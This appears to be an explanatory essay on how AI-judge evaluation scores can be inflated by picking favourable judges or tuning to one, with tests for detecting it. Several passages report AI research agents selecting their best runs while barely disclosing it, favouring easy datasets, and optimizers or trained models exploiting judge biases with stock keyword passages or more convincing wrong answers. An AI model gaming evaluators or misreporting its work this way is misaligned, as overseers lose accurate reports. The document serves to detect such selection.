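In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) built an economic model of selective reporting for credit ratings, the grades that agencies give to bonds and similar assets. They wanted to know how ratings could have been too high before the 2008 financial crisis even if every agency had been honest.

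In the model, a seller owns an asset that will pay an uncertain amount. For a small fee, the seller can get a private rating from one agency, and then from a second. Each rating equals the true payout plus a random error that averages zero. The seller chooses whether to publish neither, one or both ratings, paying a further fee for each one published, and then auctions the asset. Buyers pay more if they expect a higher payout and if they are more certain of it.

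The seller therefore has a reason to publish the lower rating as well as a reason to hide it. A second rating makes buyers surer, but a low one makes the asset look worse. If the lower rating is far enough below the higher one, the seller hides it. Published ratings are then too high on average, though each agency's ratings are right on average. If the seller always hides the lower of two, the bias is the 0.56s of the best-of-two calculation. (The paper's own example uses s/π, about 0.32s, where it should have s/√π.)

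Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset complex if its ratings contain a lot of noise. In their numerical example, the bias grows with complexity, because two noisier ratings tend to lie further apart. The bias collapses once ratings are too noisy for sellers to find them worth buying. Before that point, a seller can earn more from a complex asset than from a simple one, so it has a reason to make its products hard to rate. Adding agencies never reduces the bias and can increase it, since the seller has more ratings to pick from.

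This bias arises only if buyers take published ratings at face value. If they understood that sellers choose which ratings to publish, they would treat a missing rating as a bad one, and sellers would have to publish everything. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that buyers did take ratings at face value before the crisis, because they had learned to trust ratings on simple assets and did not notice that the assets had changed. The paper shows that bias can arise in this way but offers only suggestive evidence that it did.

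A reader of an AI evaluation can make the same correction with the best-of-K formula. Larch ran six judge configurations, got scores of 68, 70, 74, 77, 81 and 84, and published the 84. The scores have a standard deviation of 6.2, and the multiplier for six configurations is 1.27. A customer who knew this would subtract 7.9 points (6.2 × 1.27) from 84 and get 76.1, close to the six scores' average of 75.7.

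Customers rarely know how many configurations a company tried, so they can't tell how much to discount its score. With the same spread, the right discount is 5.3 points for three configurations and 12.7 for thirty. Customers also can't safely apply one discount to every company, because a rival that ran a single configuration and reported its score of 76 would be marked down to 68, and would have good reason to start shopping too.

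### Which assumptions carry over to AI judges

AI developers can try out judges privately, as issuers of securities can with credit rating agencies, but developers can do it more easily. When Skreta and Veldkamp wrote, two agencies together had 80% of the ratings business. An AI developer can choose among dozens of models and reword the prompt for each.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results also fit the idea that complexity adds noise. They compared AI judges with averages of human ratings on a 7-point scale. The average error per sentence was more than half a point for 3% of judge configurations when rating sentiment (how positive or negative a sentence is), and for 83% when rating toxicity, on which people agree less. A developer that can choose both the task and the judge can therefore gain more from subjective tasks.

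AI judges, however, are biased. Family preference makes shopping easier than in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, because a developer has some idea which judges will favor it before it runs any evaluations. Skreta and Veldkamp also sketch a version in which agencies inflate ratings to win business but lose reputation if they go too far. This matters less for AI judges, because a language model earns nothing by giving high marks, but a company that sells evaluations would have the same incentive to inflate scores as a rating agency.

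The seller probably also has less reason to publish a second rating. Bond buyers pay for certainty, but a score confirmed by a second judge ranks no higher on a leaderboard.

### When rankings are safe and pass marks are not

Changing the judge often leaves the ranking alone. Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ShoppingComp*, tested AI shopping assistants on questions with many requirements, such as a gaming monitor with particular ports and a stand that rotates. One of their measures is the share of requirements that the recommended products meet. As a check, they had three judges score three of the models on it:

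| Candidate | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | DeepSeek v3.2 as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3% | 41.1% | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 36.6% | 49.6% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 46.1% | 34.1% | 48.3% | 42.8% |

The order is the same under all three judges, while the top model's score ranges from 41% to 54%. In the notation used earlier for judge effects (a), candidate effects (b) and interactions (γ), the difference between candidates c and d under judge j is

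(b_c − b_d) + (γ_jc − γ_jd)

The judge effect a_j cancels, so the judge can reverse the order only if its special treatment of one candidate is larger than the difference in quality. In Tou and colleagues' table, the interactions never exceed 0.5 points, and neighbouring models are at least 2 points apart on average. The judges' averages differ by 13 points, but this difference affects all three models equally.

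A pass mark has no such protection, because the judge effect directly changes each model's score. With a pass mark of 45%, all three models would pass under Gemini or GPT-5 and fail under DeepSeek.

MindEval shows the same thing with five models. It consists of 50 simulated mental-health support sessions, and Zhu and colleagues' judges scored them from 1 to 5:

| Candidate | Qwen judge | Llama judge | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Panel mean |
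|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 4.67 | 4.05 | 4.72 | 4.84 | 4.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.39 | 3.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.90 | 4.49 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 3.31 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.70 | 4.29 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 2.85 | 3.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.26 | 3.38 | 2.32 | 1.69 | 1.74 | 2.48 |

All of the five judges except Qwen rank the models in the same order. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a detailed clinical marking scheme leaves judges less room to reward their own style. But with a pass mark of 4.0, four models pass under the Llama judge and only one passes under each of the others.

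A narrow lead doesn't depend on the choice of judge if every judge ranks that pair the same way. GPT leads Gemini by only 0.08 points on the panel mean, but it leads under every judge. The choice of judge did matter for a narrow lead in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can explain the inner workings of neural networks. The paper's two judges agreed on third and fourth place for the quality of the explanations but disagreed on the order of the top two, which were 0.01 apart under each judge.

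Some rankings change much more. Han and Kim took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and had five AI judges compare the same answers. They then ranked the nine systems by the human votes and by each judge's votes. The two judges closest to the human ranking each reversed 2 of the 36 pairs of systems, and the furthest, GPT-6 Luna, reversed 15. Leniency cannot explain these reversals, because the judges compared answers in pairs instead of scoring each one.

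The judge most favourable to a company's systems was not always the company's own model. Compared with human voters, GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, raised the win rate of Anthropic's systems by 24.5 percentage points. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 raised it by 10.1 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered it by 10.4. Han and Kim ran GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning turned off and could not tell whether the model or the setting caused the increase, but a shopper could choose either. Human votes reflect taste as well as quality, so a judge that departs from them is not necessarily wrong.

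Even a stable ranking is safe only if the same judge scores every candidate. On MindEval, if only GPT's developer could choose a judge, it would choose Llama, whose score of 4.51 would put GPT above Claude's panel mean of 4.43. In the *ShoppingComp* check, GPT-5's score under its own judge is 49.6%, just above Gemini's average of 49.2%.

An evaluator who needs a pass mark can therefore set it at the score the same judge gives a reference model on the same questions. On MindEval, if a model must score higher than GPT-5.2 to pass, Claude passes and the other three models fail under four of the five judges. The evaluator should name the reference model before seeing any scores, because choosing it afterwards would be another way to shop for a result.

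## Detecting results picked from many judge configurations

Authors seldom publish how many configurations they tried (K), so a reader has to look for other signs of selection. A rerun of Larch's published configuration will give about 84 again, because it repeats only the highest-scoring one. A customer has to give the same answers to different judges to find out how much the 84 depends on the judge.

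Each choice about the judge multiplies the number of possible configurations. Vaccaro lists choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results, including the model version, the prompt wording, how they treat refusals and how they combine repeated runs. Someone with four judge models, three prompts, two rating scales and two rules for refusals has 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations, and could defend any of them to a reviewer.

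### Average risk and worst case

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues measured how easily such choices produce false findings. Their models labelled texts instead of judging AI answers, but the two tasks are closely related. The team collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had human labels. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. They ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

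They then tested 2,361 hypotheses a social scientist might have, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each configuration's labels. A configuration's conclusion counted as wrong if its labels and the human labels gave different results for whether there was a statistically significant difference, or for its direction.

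Baumann and colleagues distinguish the risk of a wrong conclusion from its feasibility. The risk is the share of configurations that lead to a wrong conclusion, which is also the chance that an honest researcher who picks one at random will reach a wrong conclusion. A wrong conclusion is feasible if at least one configuration leads to it, which is all a dishonest researcher needs. If one configuration in 50 gives a false positive, the risk is 2%, but someone who tries all 50 will find it.

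| Wrong conclusion | Risk with GPT-4o | Feasible with all 18 models | Feasible with the seven best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference where human labels show none | 26.3% | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| No difference where human labels show one | 31.7% | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| A difference in the wrong direction | 4.3% | 68.3% | – |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o, it was (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3)/2, or about 31%, the lowest of any model. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%. A researcher could also have reached the right answer for 99.2% of the hypotheses without a difference and 96.2% of those with one, so for most hypotheses either conclusion could have been published.

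Restricting the choice to good models offers only limited protection, even though configurations share many of their errors. The seven best models had an average false-positive risk of 27%, and with at least five prompts each they make 35 or more configurations. About 70% of the hypotheses without a difference had a false positive in at least one of these configurations. If the configurations erred independently, almost every such hypothesis would have had one. The false positives are concentrated on certain questions, and a reader who sees only one published result can't tell whether it answers one of those questions.

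These rates probably overstate the danger somewhat. "No difference" means only that the human labels showed no significant difference, so some of the false positives may be real differences that the labels narrowly missed. The models are also old now. In the study, conclusions were least reliable when the result was close to the significance threshold, which readers can check without rerunning anything. Results near that threshold deserve suspicion, and so do scores just above a pass mark.

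### Choosing among model variants

The same selection can happen when the judges stay fixed and a developer varies the model being judged. On Chatbot Arena, where the judges are human voters, companies could test unreleased models under code names and publish a score only for the model they released. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified many of these models by asking each one who had trained it. They counted 27 from Meta in early 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller company that also competes on the leaderboard.

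The paper gives two different estimates of the gain from testing multiple variants. Its summary of findings gives about 100 rating points for ten variants, but its description of the simulation gives about 50 points for 20. By the best-of-K formula, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second.

A small live test supports the lower figure. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of one Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them on the leaderboard. Two random draws differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so a gap of 38 points suggests a standard deviation of about 34, although one pair is very little evidence. They also submitted two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the margin of error.

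Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, but this covers only luck in the voting. With 3,000 votes, that luck has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so by the formula the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points, close to Arena's estimate. Singh and colleagues also count real differences between the variants. Arena argues that a variant that really wins more votes deserves its higher score, and that new votes soon remove the effect of luck.

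That defence is reasonable for choosing among models, but not for choosing among judges. Larch's six scores are all for the same answers, so the differences between them don't reflect better work. A lenient judge will also still be lenient on fresh data.

Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, last updated in April 2026, companies may still test several unreleased variants, see the scores privately and withdraw any variant. If a company releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Companies can't stop a test of a model that is already public, and Arena publishes its score. Singh and colleagues had asked for every variant's score to be published and for a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time. The policy requires neither, so readers of the leaderboard still can't find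 out K.

### Selection by AI research agents

AI agents that run their own experiments can select results without being told to. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from InnovationEval, a study of agents doing machine-learning research. The agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection briefly or not at all, although their working transcripts showed that they were aware of it. After the evaluators removed the selection that the rules prohibited, little of the claimed improvement remained.

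Not all agents do this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which researchers read all the code and model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people asked had expected them to cherry-pick or to search for a significant result.

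In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo and colleagues let two research systems choose from 20 test datasets of varying difficulty. When one system could see the best published score on each dataset, it favored those with high scores, taking 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores. The other system took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its runs, whatever the order, apparently as an arbitrary default. How either system would choose an AI judge remains untested.

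Selection is hard to catch by reading the final report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas analysed the same data and often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. Yet 86% of their reports passed a methodological review by AI, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. The bias lay in which defensible analysis each agent reported.

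Access to logs and code makes flaws easier to detect. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in AI-written papers, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code as well. But a published number can appear in the logs and still lack proper support. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in agents' papers by hand. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five matched a number in the agent's files that came from a different experiment, metric or run. A reader with access to the logs should therefore find the exact run behind the published score, then count the runs that used other judges.

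An agent also offers a check that a human researcher can't, because it can be restarted with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. They run the agent's final analysis on many random subsets of the data and sort the subsets by whether the result looks at least as strong as the published one. Then they restart the agent on subsets of both kinds and record how often it picks the same analysis again. This gives a corrected p-value (the p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect):

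corrected p = p × P(agent picks this analysis, given a result at least this strong) / P(agent picks this analysis)

If the agent is equally likely to pick the analysis whatever the result, the ratio is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If it is twice as likely to pick the analysis when the result looks strong, the ratio is 2 and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol had a ratio of nearly 2, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna had a ratio of 2.42, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its own search.

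An evaluator could adapt the method to an agent that chooses its own judge. They would restart the agent on different subsets of the questions and check whether it picks the reported judge more often on subsets where that judge gives favourable results. The method relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately, and it can't detect selection by a person who reworded the agent's instructions after seeing the results.

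### The rank test

If the answers are published, readers can score them again with other judges and see where the reported judge ranks, even though they can't rerun the human author's choice of judge.

1. Write down the claim that the result supports. For a pass mark, this is the candidate's score. For a comparison, it is the candidate's lead over its rivals.
2. List four other judges of similar ability that the author could have used at the time. Do this before scoring anything, because a critic who picks the strictest judges afterwards is shopping too.
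3. Score the answers with all five judges, using the published prompt and rating scale. Include the reported judge. If it no longer gives roughly the published result, find out why before going on, since its developer may have updated the model.
4. Rank the judges by how strongly they support the claim, and note the size of the gaps. First place means little if all five judges are within half a point of each other.

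The choice of measure in the first step can change the answer. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Qwen tied for first place on MT-Bench under the Qwen judge. Suppose Qwen's developer had announced that result. If we rank the five judges by the raw score they gave Qwen, the Qwen judge comes second, behind the Llama judge. But the claim is about Qwen's place, which depends on its score relative to its rivals'. By that measure, the Qwen judge is the most favourable of the five, because it put Qwen level with its best rival, while the other four put it between 0.67 and 2.72 points behind.

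If the author chose one of the five judges uniformly at random, the reported judge will be the most favourable one time in five. A single such result is therefore weak evidence that the author picked the judge for its outcome. The probability that three independent results all come from the most favourable of five judges is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125, or 0.8%.

The test is weaker against authors who try only a few judges. If an author tries J of the five judges, picked at random, and reports the most favourable one, that judge ranks first whenever the most favourable of all five is among those J, which has probability J/5.

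| Judges the author tried | Reported judge ranks first | First in three results out of three | First in at least five results out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 20% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 40% | 6% | 37% |
| 3 | 60% | 22% | 83% |
| 4 | 80% | 51% | 99% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If an author always tries two judges and reports the better result, a test on three results will usually fail to detect it, and a test on ten results will fail more than half the time. Passing the test on a handful of results is therefore weak evidence of honesty. The test works best on a large collection, such as all the papers that report scores on one benchmark.

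The results also have to be independent. If a team picks a judge for its first paper and keeps it for the next two, it has chosen a judge only once, and the probability of three first places may be close to one in five.

### Telling habit from selection

A high rank shows that the reported judge favours the result, but the author may never have tried another judge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 studies used a judge from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 of those 36 used no other family. Claude models appeared in only six studies, mostly as a cross-check on another judge. Baumann and colleagues also reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text and found that over 80% tested GPT models.

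Habit alone can make a judge rank first repeatedly. Suppose three teams build medical chatbots on GPT models and score them with a GPT judge because everyone in their field does. Family preference may put that judge first all three times. Another cause, according to the healthcare review, is that a judge from the candidate's family tends to share its gaps in knowledge and so misses its errors. The 1/125 figure doesn't apply here because the teams were never equally likely to choose each of the five judges.

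To tell habit from selection, readers can check which judges a team uses when its usual judge doesn't help it. If teams use GPT judges just as often for chatbots built on Claude or Gemini, habit is enough to explain a GPT judge for a GPT chatbot. Habit is a weaker explanation when a team has no ties to any developer but its judge always seems to come from the same family as its candidate.

Habit also explains the choice of judge family better than the rest of the configuration. A reader can keep the reported judge and repeat the rank test with the published prompt and four paraphrases of it. Family preference should affect all five prompts about equally, so the published one should rank first about one time in five. If published prompts keep ranking first across several results, someone probably chose them after seeing the scores. The author may have had a good reason, such as picking the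 prompt that agreed best with human ratings, but should then be able to provide those ratings.

A team that changes judges between papers gives the reader more evidence. Suppose it used judges A, B and C, one in each of three papers, and each was the most favourable of the three for its paper. Only one of the six ways to assign the judges to the papers produces this match, so the probability by chance is 1/6. With five papers and five judges, it is 1/120. This comparison accounts for some judges being more popular than others, because it holds the team's set of judges fixed and varies only which paper gets which judge.

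A customer who only wants to know how good a chatbot is doesn't need to know why the author chose a particular judge. A favorable judge inflates the score whether the author used it out of habit or selected it for its result, and the average of the five judges is a better estimate in both cases. Accusing someone of selective reporting requires more evidence, ideally a record of the judge runs they left out.

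## Separating real improvement from tuning to a known judge

A developer that can't choose its judge can still adjust the candidate until it suits that judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise mostly cancels over many questions, so tuning raises the score by improving quality or by exploiting the judge's bias, and the total doesn't show which. Exploiting bias is often easier. Larch would have to pay a tax expert to correct its chatbot's answers, whereas one extra line in the chatbot's prompt produces the headings that judge B rewards. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, draws the same conclusion from months of running software that rewrites its own prompts. The software drifted towards the places where the judge's scoring doesn't match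 the task's requirements, "because that is where score is cheapest", and the result is judge overfitting. Drawing judges at random removes the fixed target, but anyone given a result tuned to one judge needs to know how much of it is real.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Researchers first measured the effect on reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed to know the true quality of many answers, but human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then used best-of-n selection, in which a language model wrote n answers to each question, the proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

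As n grew, the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. It followed the curve

R = d(a − bd)

The gain in gold score over an unselected answer is R = ad − bd², where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the starting model would write. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The loss term bd² grows faster than the gain term ad, so R peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b.

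Take a = 1 and b = 0.25, round numbers chosen for the arithmetic:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Divergence | d | True gain (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Using the proxy to choose from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than using it to choose from ten, and at about 24 million answers the gain disappears. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

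Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both raised gold scores. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with the formula R = d(a − b log d), but moved much further from the starting model for the same gain. Values of d are therefore not comparable between the two methods.

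The amount of data used to train a proxy judge limits how much real improvement a developer can get by optimising against it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that with M labelled comparisons and a divergence of D (that is, d²), the achievable true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, D). Once D exceeds log M, optimising harder brings no further real gain, and a developer with few comparisons reaches that point sooner. More data raises the limit slowly. In the paper's experiments M went from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √(log M) by only 40%.

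A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to whether it is safe to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to predict which of two stories a large reference judge would prefer. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than those that answered at once. But when the researchers used both kinds to train story-writing models, the judges that answered at once produced models with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. One model trained against a reasoning judge reached 803 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) and then fell to 501. By then, a model trained against an off-the-shelf version of that judge was at 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and a follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show that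 reasoning itself caused the worse results.

Averaging several reward models or judges, known as an ensemble, is the usual remedy. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u peculiar to that judge. The average of J judges then has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Adding judges shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. In a test on school maths problems, five judges picked the best of 32 answers. Compared with a single judge, the five reduced the overstatement of quality by 0.107, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, but raised the share of picks that were right by only 0.028. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did no better than a plain average at picking right answers. The model writing the answers got only 3% of them right, which left little room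 for improvement.

### Prompts tuned to one judge

Developers can overfit to a judge without training anything, by rewriting the candidate's prompt. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, gave four models questions from Swiss law exams. Software improved each model's prompt over six rounds, using comments from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Both judges then scored the new prompts on 2,541 other questions. The gains below are in points out of 100:

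| Model answering | Tuned to lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient, scored by strict | Tuned to strict, scored by strict | Tuned to strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |
| Average | 5.73 | 6.66 | 4.22 | 3.07 |

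Prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained more on average under the strict judge than under the lenient one. Prompts tuned to the strict judge lost about a quarter of their gain when the lenient judge scored them. Part of this difference may arise because the strict judge spreads its scores more widely, which would inflate any gain measured in its points. But score spread can't explain why, for three of the four models, the prompts tuned to the lenient judge beat those tuned to the strict judge even when the strict judge scored both.

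Elganayni and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the judges' comments. The strict judge's comments were about things the answers should have left out, so its prompts accumulated prohibitions and references to particular cases. The lenient judge's comments were about omissions, and its prompts became general outlines (legal basis, analysis, conclusion) that suit almost any legal question and almost any judge. This explanation is based on reading the prompts, and the two judges differ in many ways besides leniency. Tuning to the lowest score from a panel worked poorly. Scores rose by 0.79 points under the panel and 0.99 under the lenient judge alone, but fell by 0.78 under the strict one.

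The evidence that the answers really improved is weak. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found fuller, more methodical analysis, but those are the questions where an improvement is most likely to show.

In one of Wahi's projects, the whole gain came from tuning to the judge. An agent flagged faulty clauses in contracts and explained each fault, and an AI judge compared its explanations with a human reviewer's. The prompt-rewriting software detected that the judge gave heavy weight to certain terms, so it added an instruction to open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. Counting the correctly identified defects exposed the problem. Testing on new contracts would not have, because the same judge would have rewarded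 the same terms.

### Making the judge solve the task first

For questions with a definite answer, the evaluator can make the judge harder to tune to. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. The model had to answer without showing any reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the pass rate can overstate accuracy most where the candidate often fails.

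Telling the judge to recompute the answer with the candidate's answer in view barely helped, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, which is called commit-first judging, and the rate fell to 1.2%. The candidate's answer can stay visible with this method. In a further experiment, Zhou hid the candidate's answer altogether and trained the model on the resulting verdicts, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

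Commit-first judging fails when the judge's own answer is wrong. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had software search for high-scoring solutions to small programming tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. One task was to merge overlapping ranges of numbers. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of 96 solutions in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed hidden tests. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, no solution in either run scored well and failed the hidden tests. On a second task, reading durations from text, commit-first judging increased the number of high-scoring solutions that failed hidden tests from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed input, so the search was rewarded for finding solutions that did the same.

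A quick test can predict this. Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times and ran the solutions through the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the ranges task once in three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time and, as an ordinary judge, was fooled by only 4 of 96 solutions. Neither model ever solved the durations task. Opus may therefore have succeeded with commit-first judging on the ranges task partly by luck, because it doesn't reliably find the correct solution it committed to. An evaluator should test the judge's committed answer before scoring other solutions against it.

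Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, checked 24 judge configurations from eight popular software packages and found that none used commit-first judging. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate's answer already in view, the version that Zhou found ineffective. Commit-first judging also works only when a judge can check whether two answers match. Larch could use it to check the amount of tax owed, but not to judge how clearly the chatbot explains that amount.

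### The held-out judge test

For open-ended answers, the evaluator can measure how much of a gain survives a change of judge.

1. Before tuning begins, set aside new questions, a held-out judge and a sample with ground truth. The held-out judge should come from a different family than both the development judge and the candidate. If the development judge was itself tuned to human labels, use different labels here: one of Wahi's judges matched the reference scores for 80% of the 15 codebases used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54.
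2. Keep the results away from whoever is doing the tuning. A held-out judge that guides revisions becomes a second development judge.
3. Score the old and new versions on the new questions with both judges, and check both versions against the ground truth.
4. Divide the gain under the held-out judge by the gain under the development judge. This is the share of the gain that transfers.

A lenient held-out judge does no harm, because the test compares each judge only with itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down but can't make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. A judge that squeezes its scores into a narrow range is a problem, because it makes every gain look small. Evaluators can correct for this by comparing how far apart the two judges place the same pair of reference systems.

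Suppose Larch revises its chatbot, correcting some outdated tax rules and adding headings. Larch uses judge B as the development judge and holds out judge A. It also has 400 questions with known answers.

| Measure | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B (development) | 74 | 84 | 10 |
| Judge A (held out) | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Correct answers | 61% | 66% | 5 percentage points |

The share of the gain that transfers is 4/10, or 40%. A and B each placed Larch's two rivals 10 points apart, so their points are comparable. If Larch had held out judge C, which placed the rivals 7 points apart, a 4-point gain would equal 4 × 10/7 = 5.7 points on A's scale, and the share would be 57%.

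Comparing the answers with the ground truth shows whether the improvement is real. If 32 answers changed from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, the net gain is 20 answers in 400, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8 points. Larch's chatbot did improve, but judge B's 10-point gain overstates the improvement. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval would include zero.

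Both judges must score the same new questions, because a gain can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the judge. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite the prompts of an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. On the 24 tasks used to choose the best prompt, the score rose by 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 500 tasks about other topics, with the same judges, it rose by 0.079. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorised answers to training questions, but even on those questions the gain was only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues attribute the larger gain on the 24 tasks to luck, because the software kept the best of seven prompts on a small set of tasks with noisy scores.

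The judges and the agent's model all came from OpenAI, so Lumer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 12 of the new tasks. The gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the original judges. But based on the spread of results in the main test, an average over 12 tasks has a margin of error of about 0.18, which is larger than either gain. One part of the score, the share of citations that led to a real document in the collection, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It rose from 82.7% to 91.3% over 200 new tasks.

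As in the legal study, the kind of feedback affected the results. When the software received comments on each aspect of a report, the average gain on new tasks was 0.075. When it received only an overall score, the new prompts did slightly worse than the original (an average change of −0.021). Each average covers just two runs.

The choice of development judge sometimes makes little difference. In *QUBRIC* (2026), models trained with rewards from three different judges scored about equally well under a separate evaluation judge. An evaluator can also hold out several judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks a training judge against three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Requiring agreement filters out the quirks of any one judge, but not quirks that all three share.

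### When judges share an error

In Zhou's maths experiment, training did not make the model more accurate, but held-out judges still passed more of its answers. These judges, Gemma and Llama, came from different model families than the training judge and scored the same answers. Based on the published acceptance rates, the pass rate rose by about 20 percentage points under the training judge, 12 under Gemma and 5 under Llama. On the held-out judge test, about 60% of the gain would have appeared to transfer with Gemma, or 24% with Llama. Even requiring all three judges to agree let through 55% of the wrong answers.

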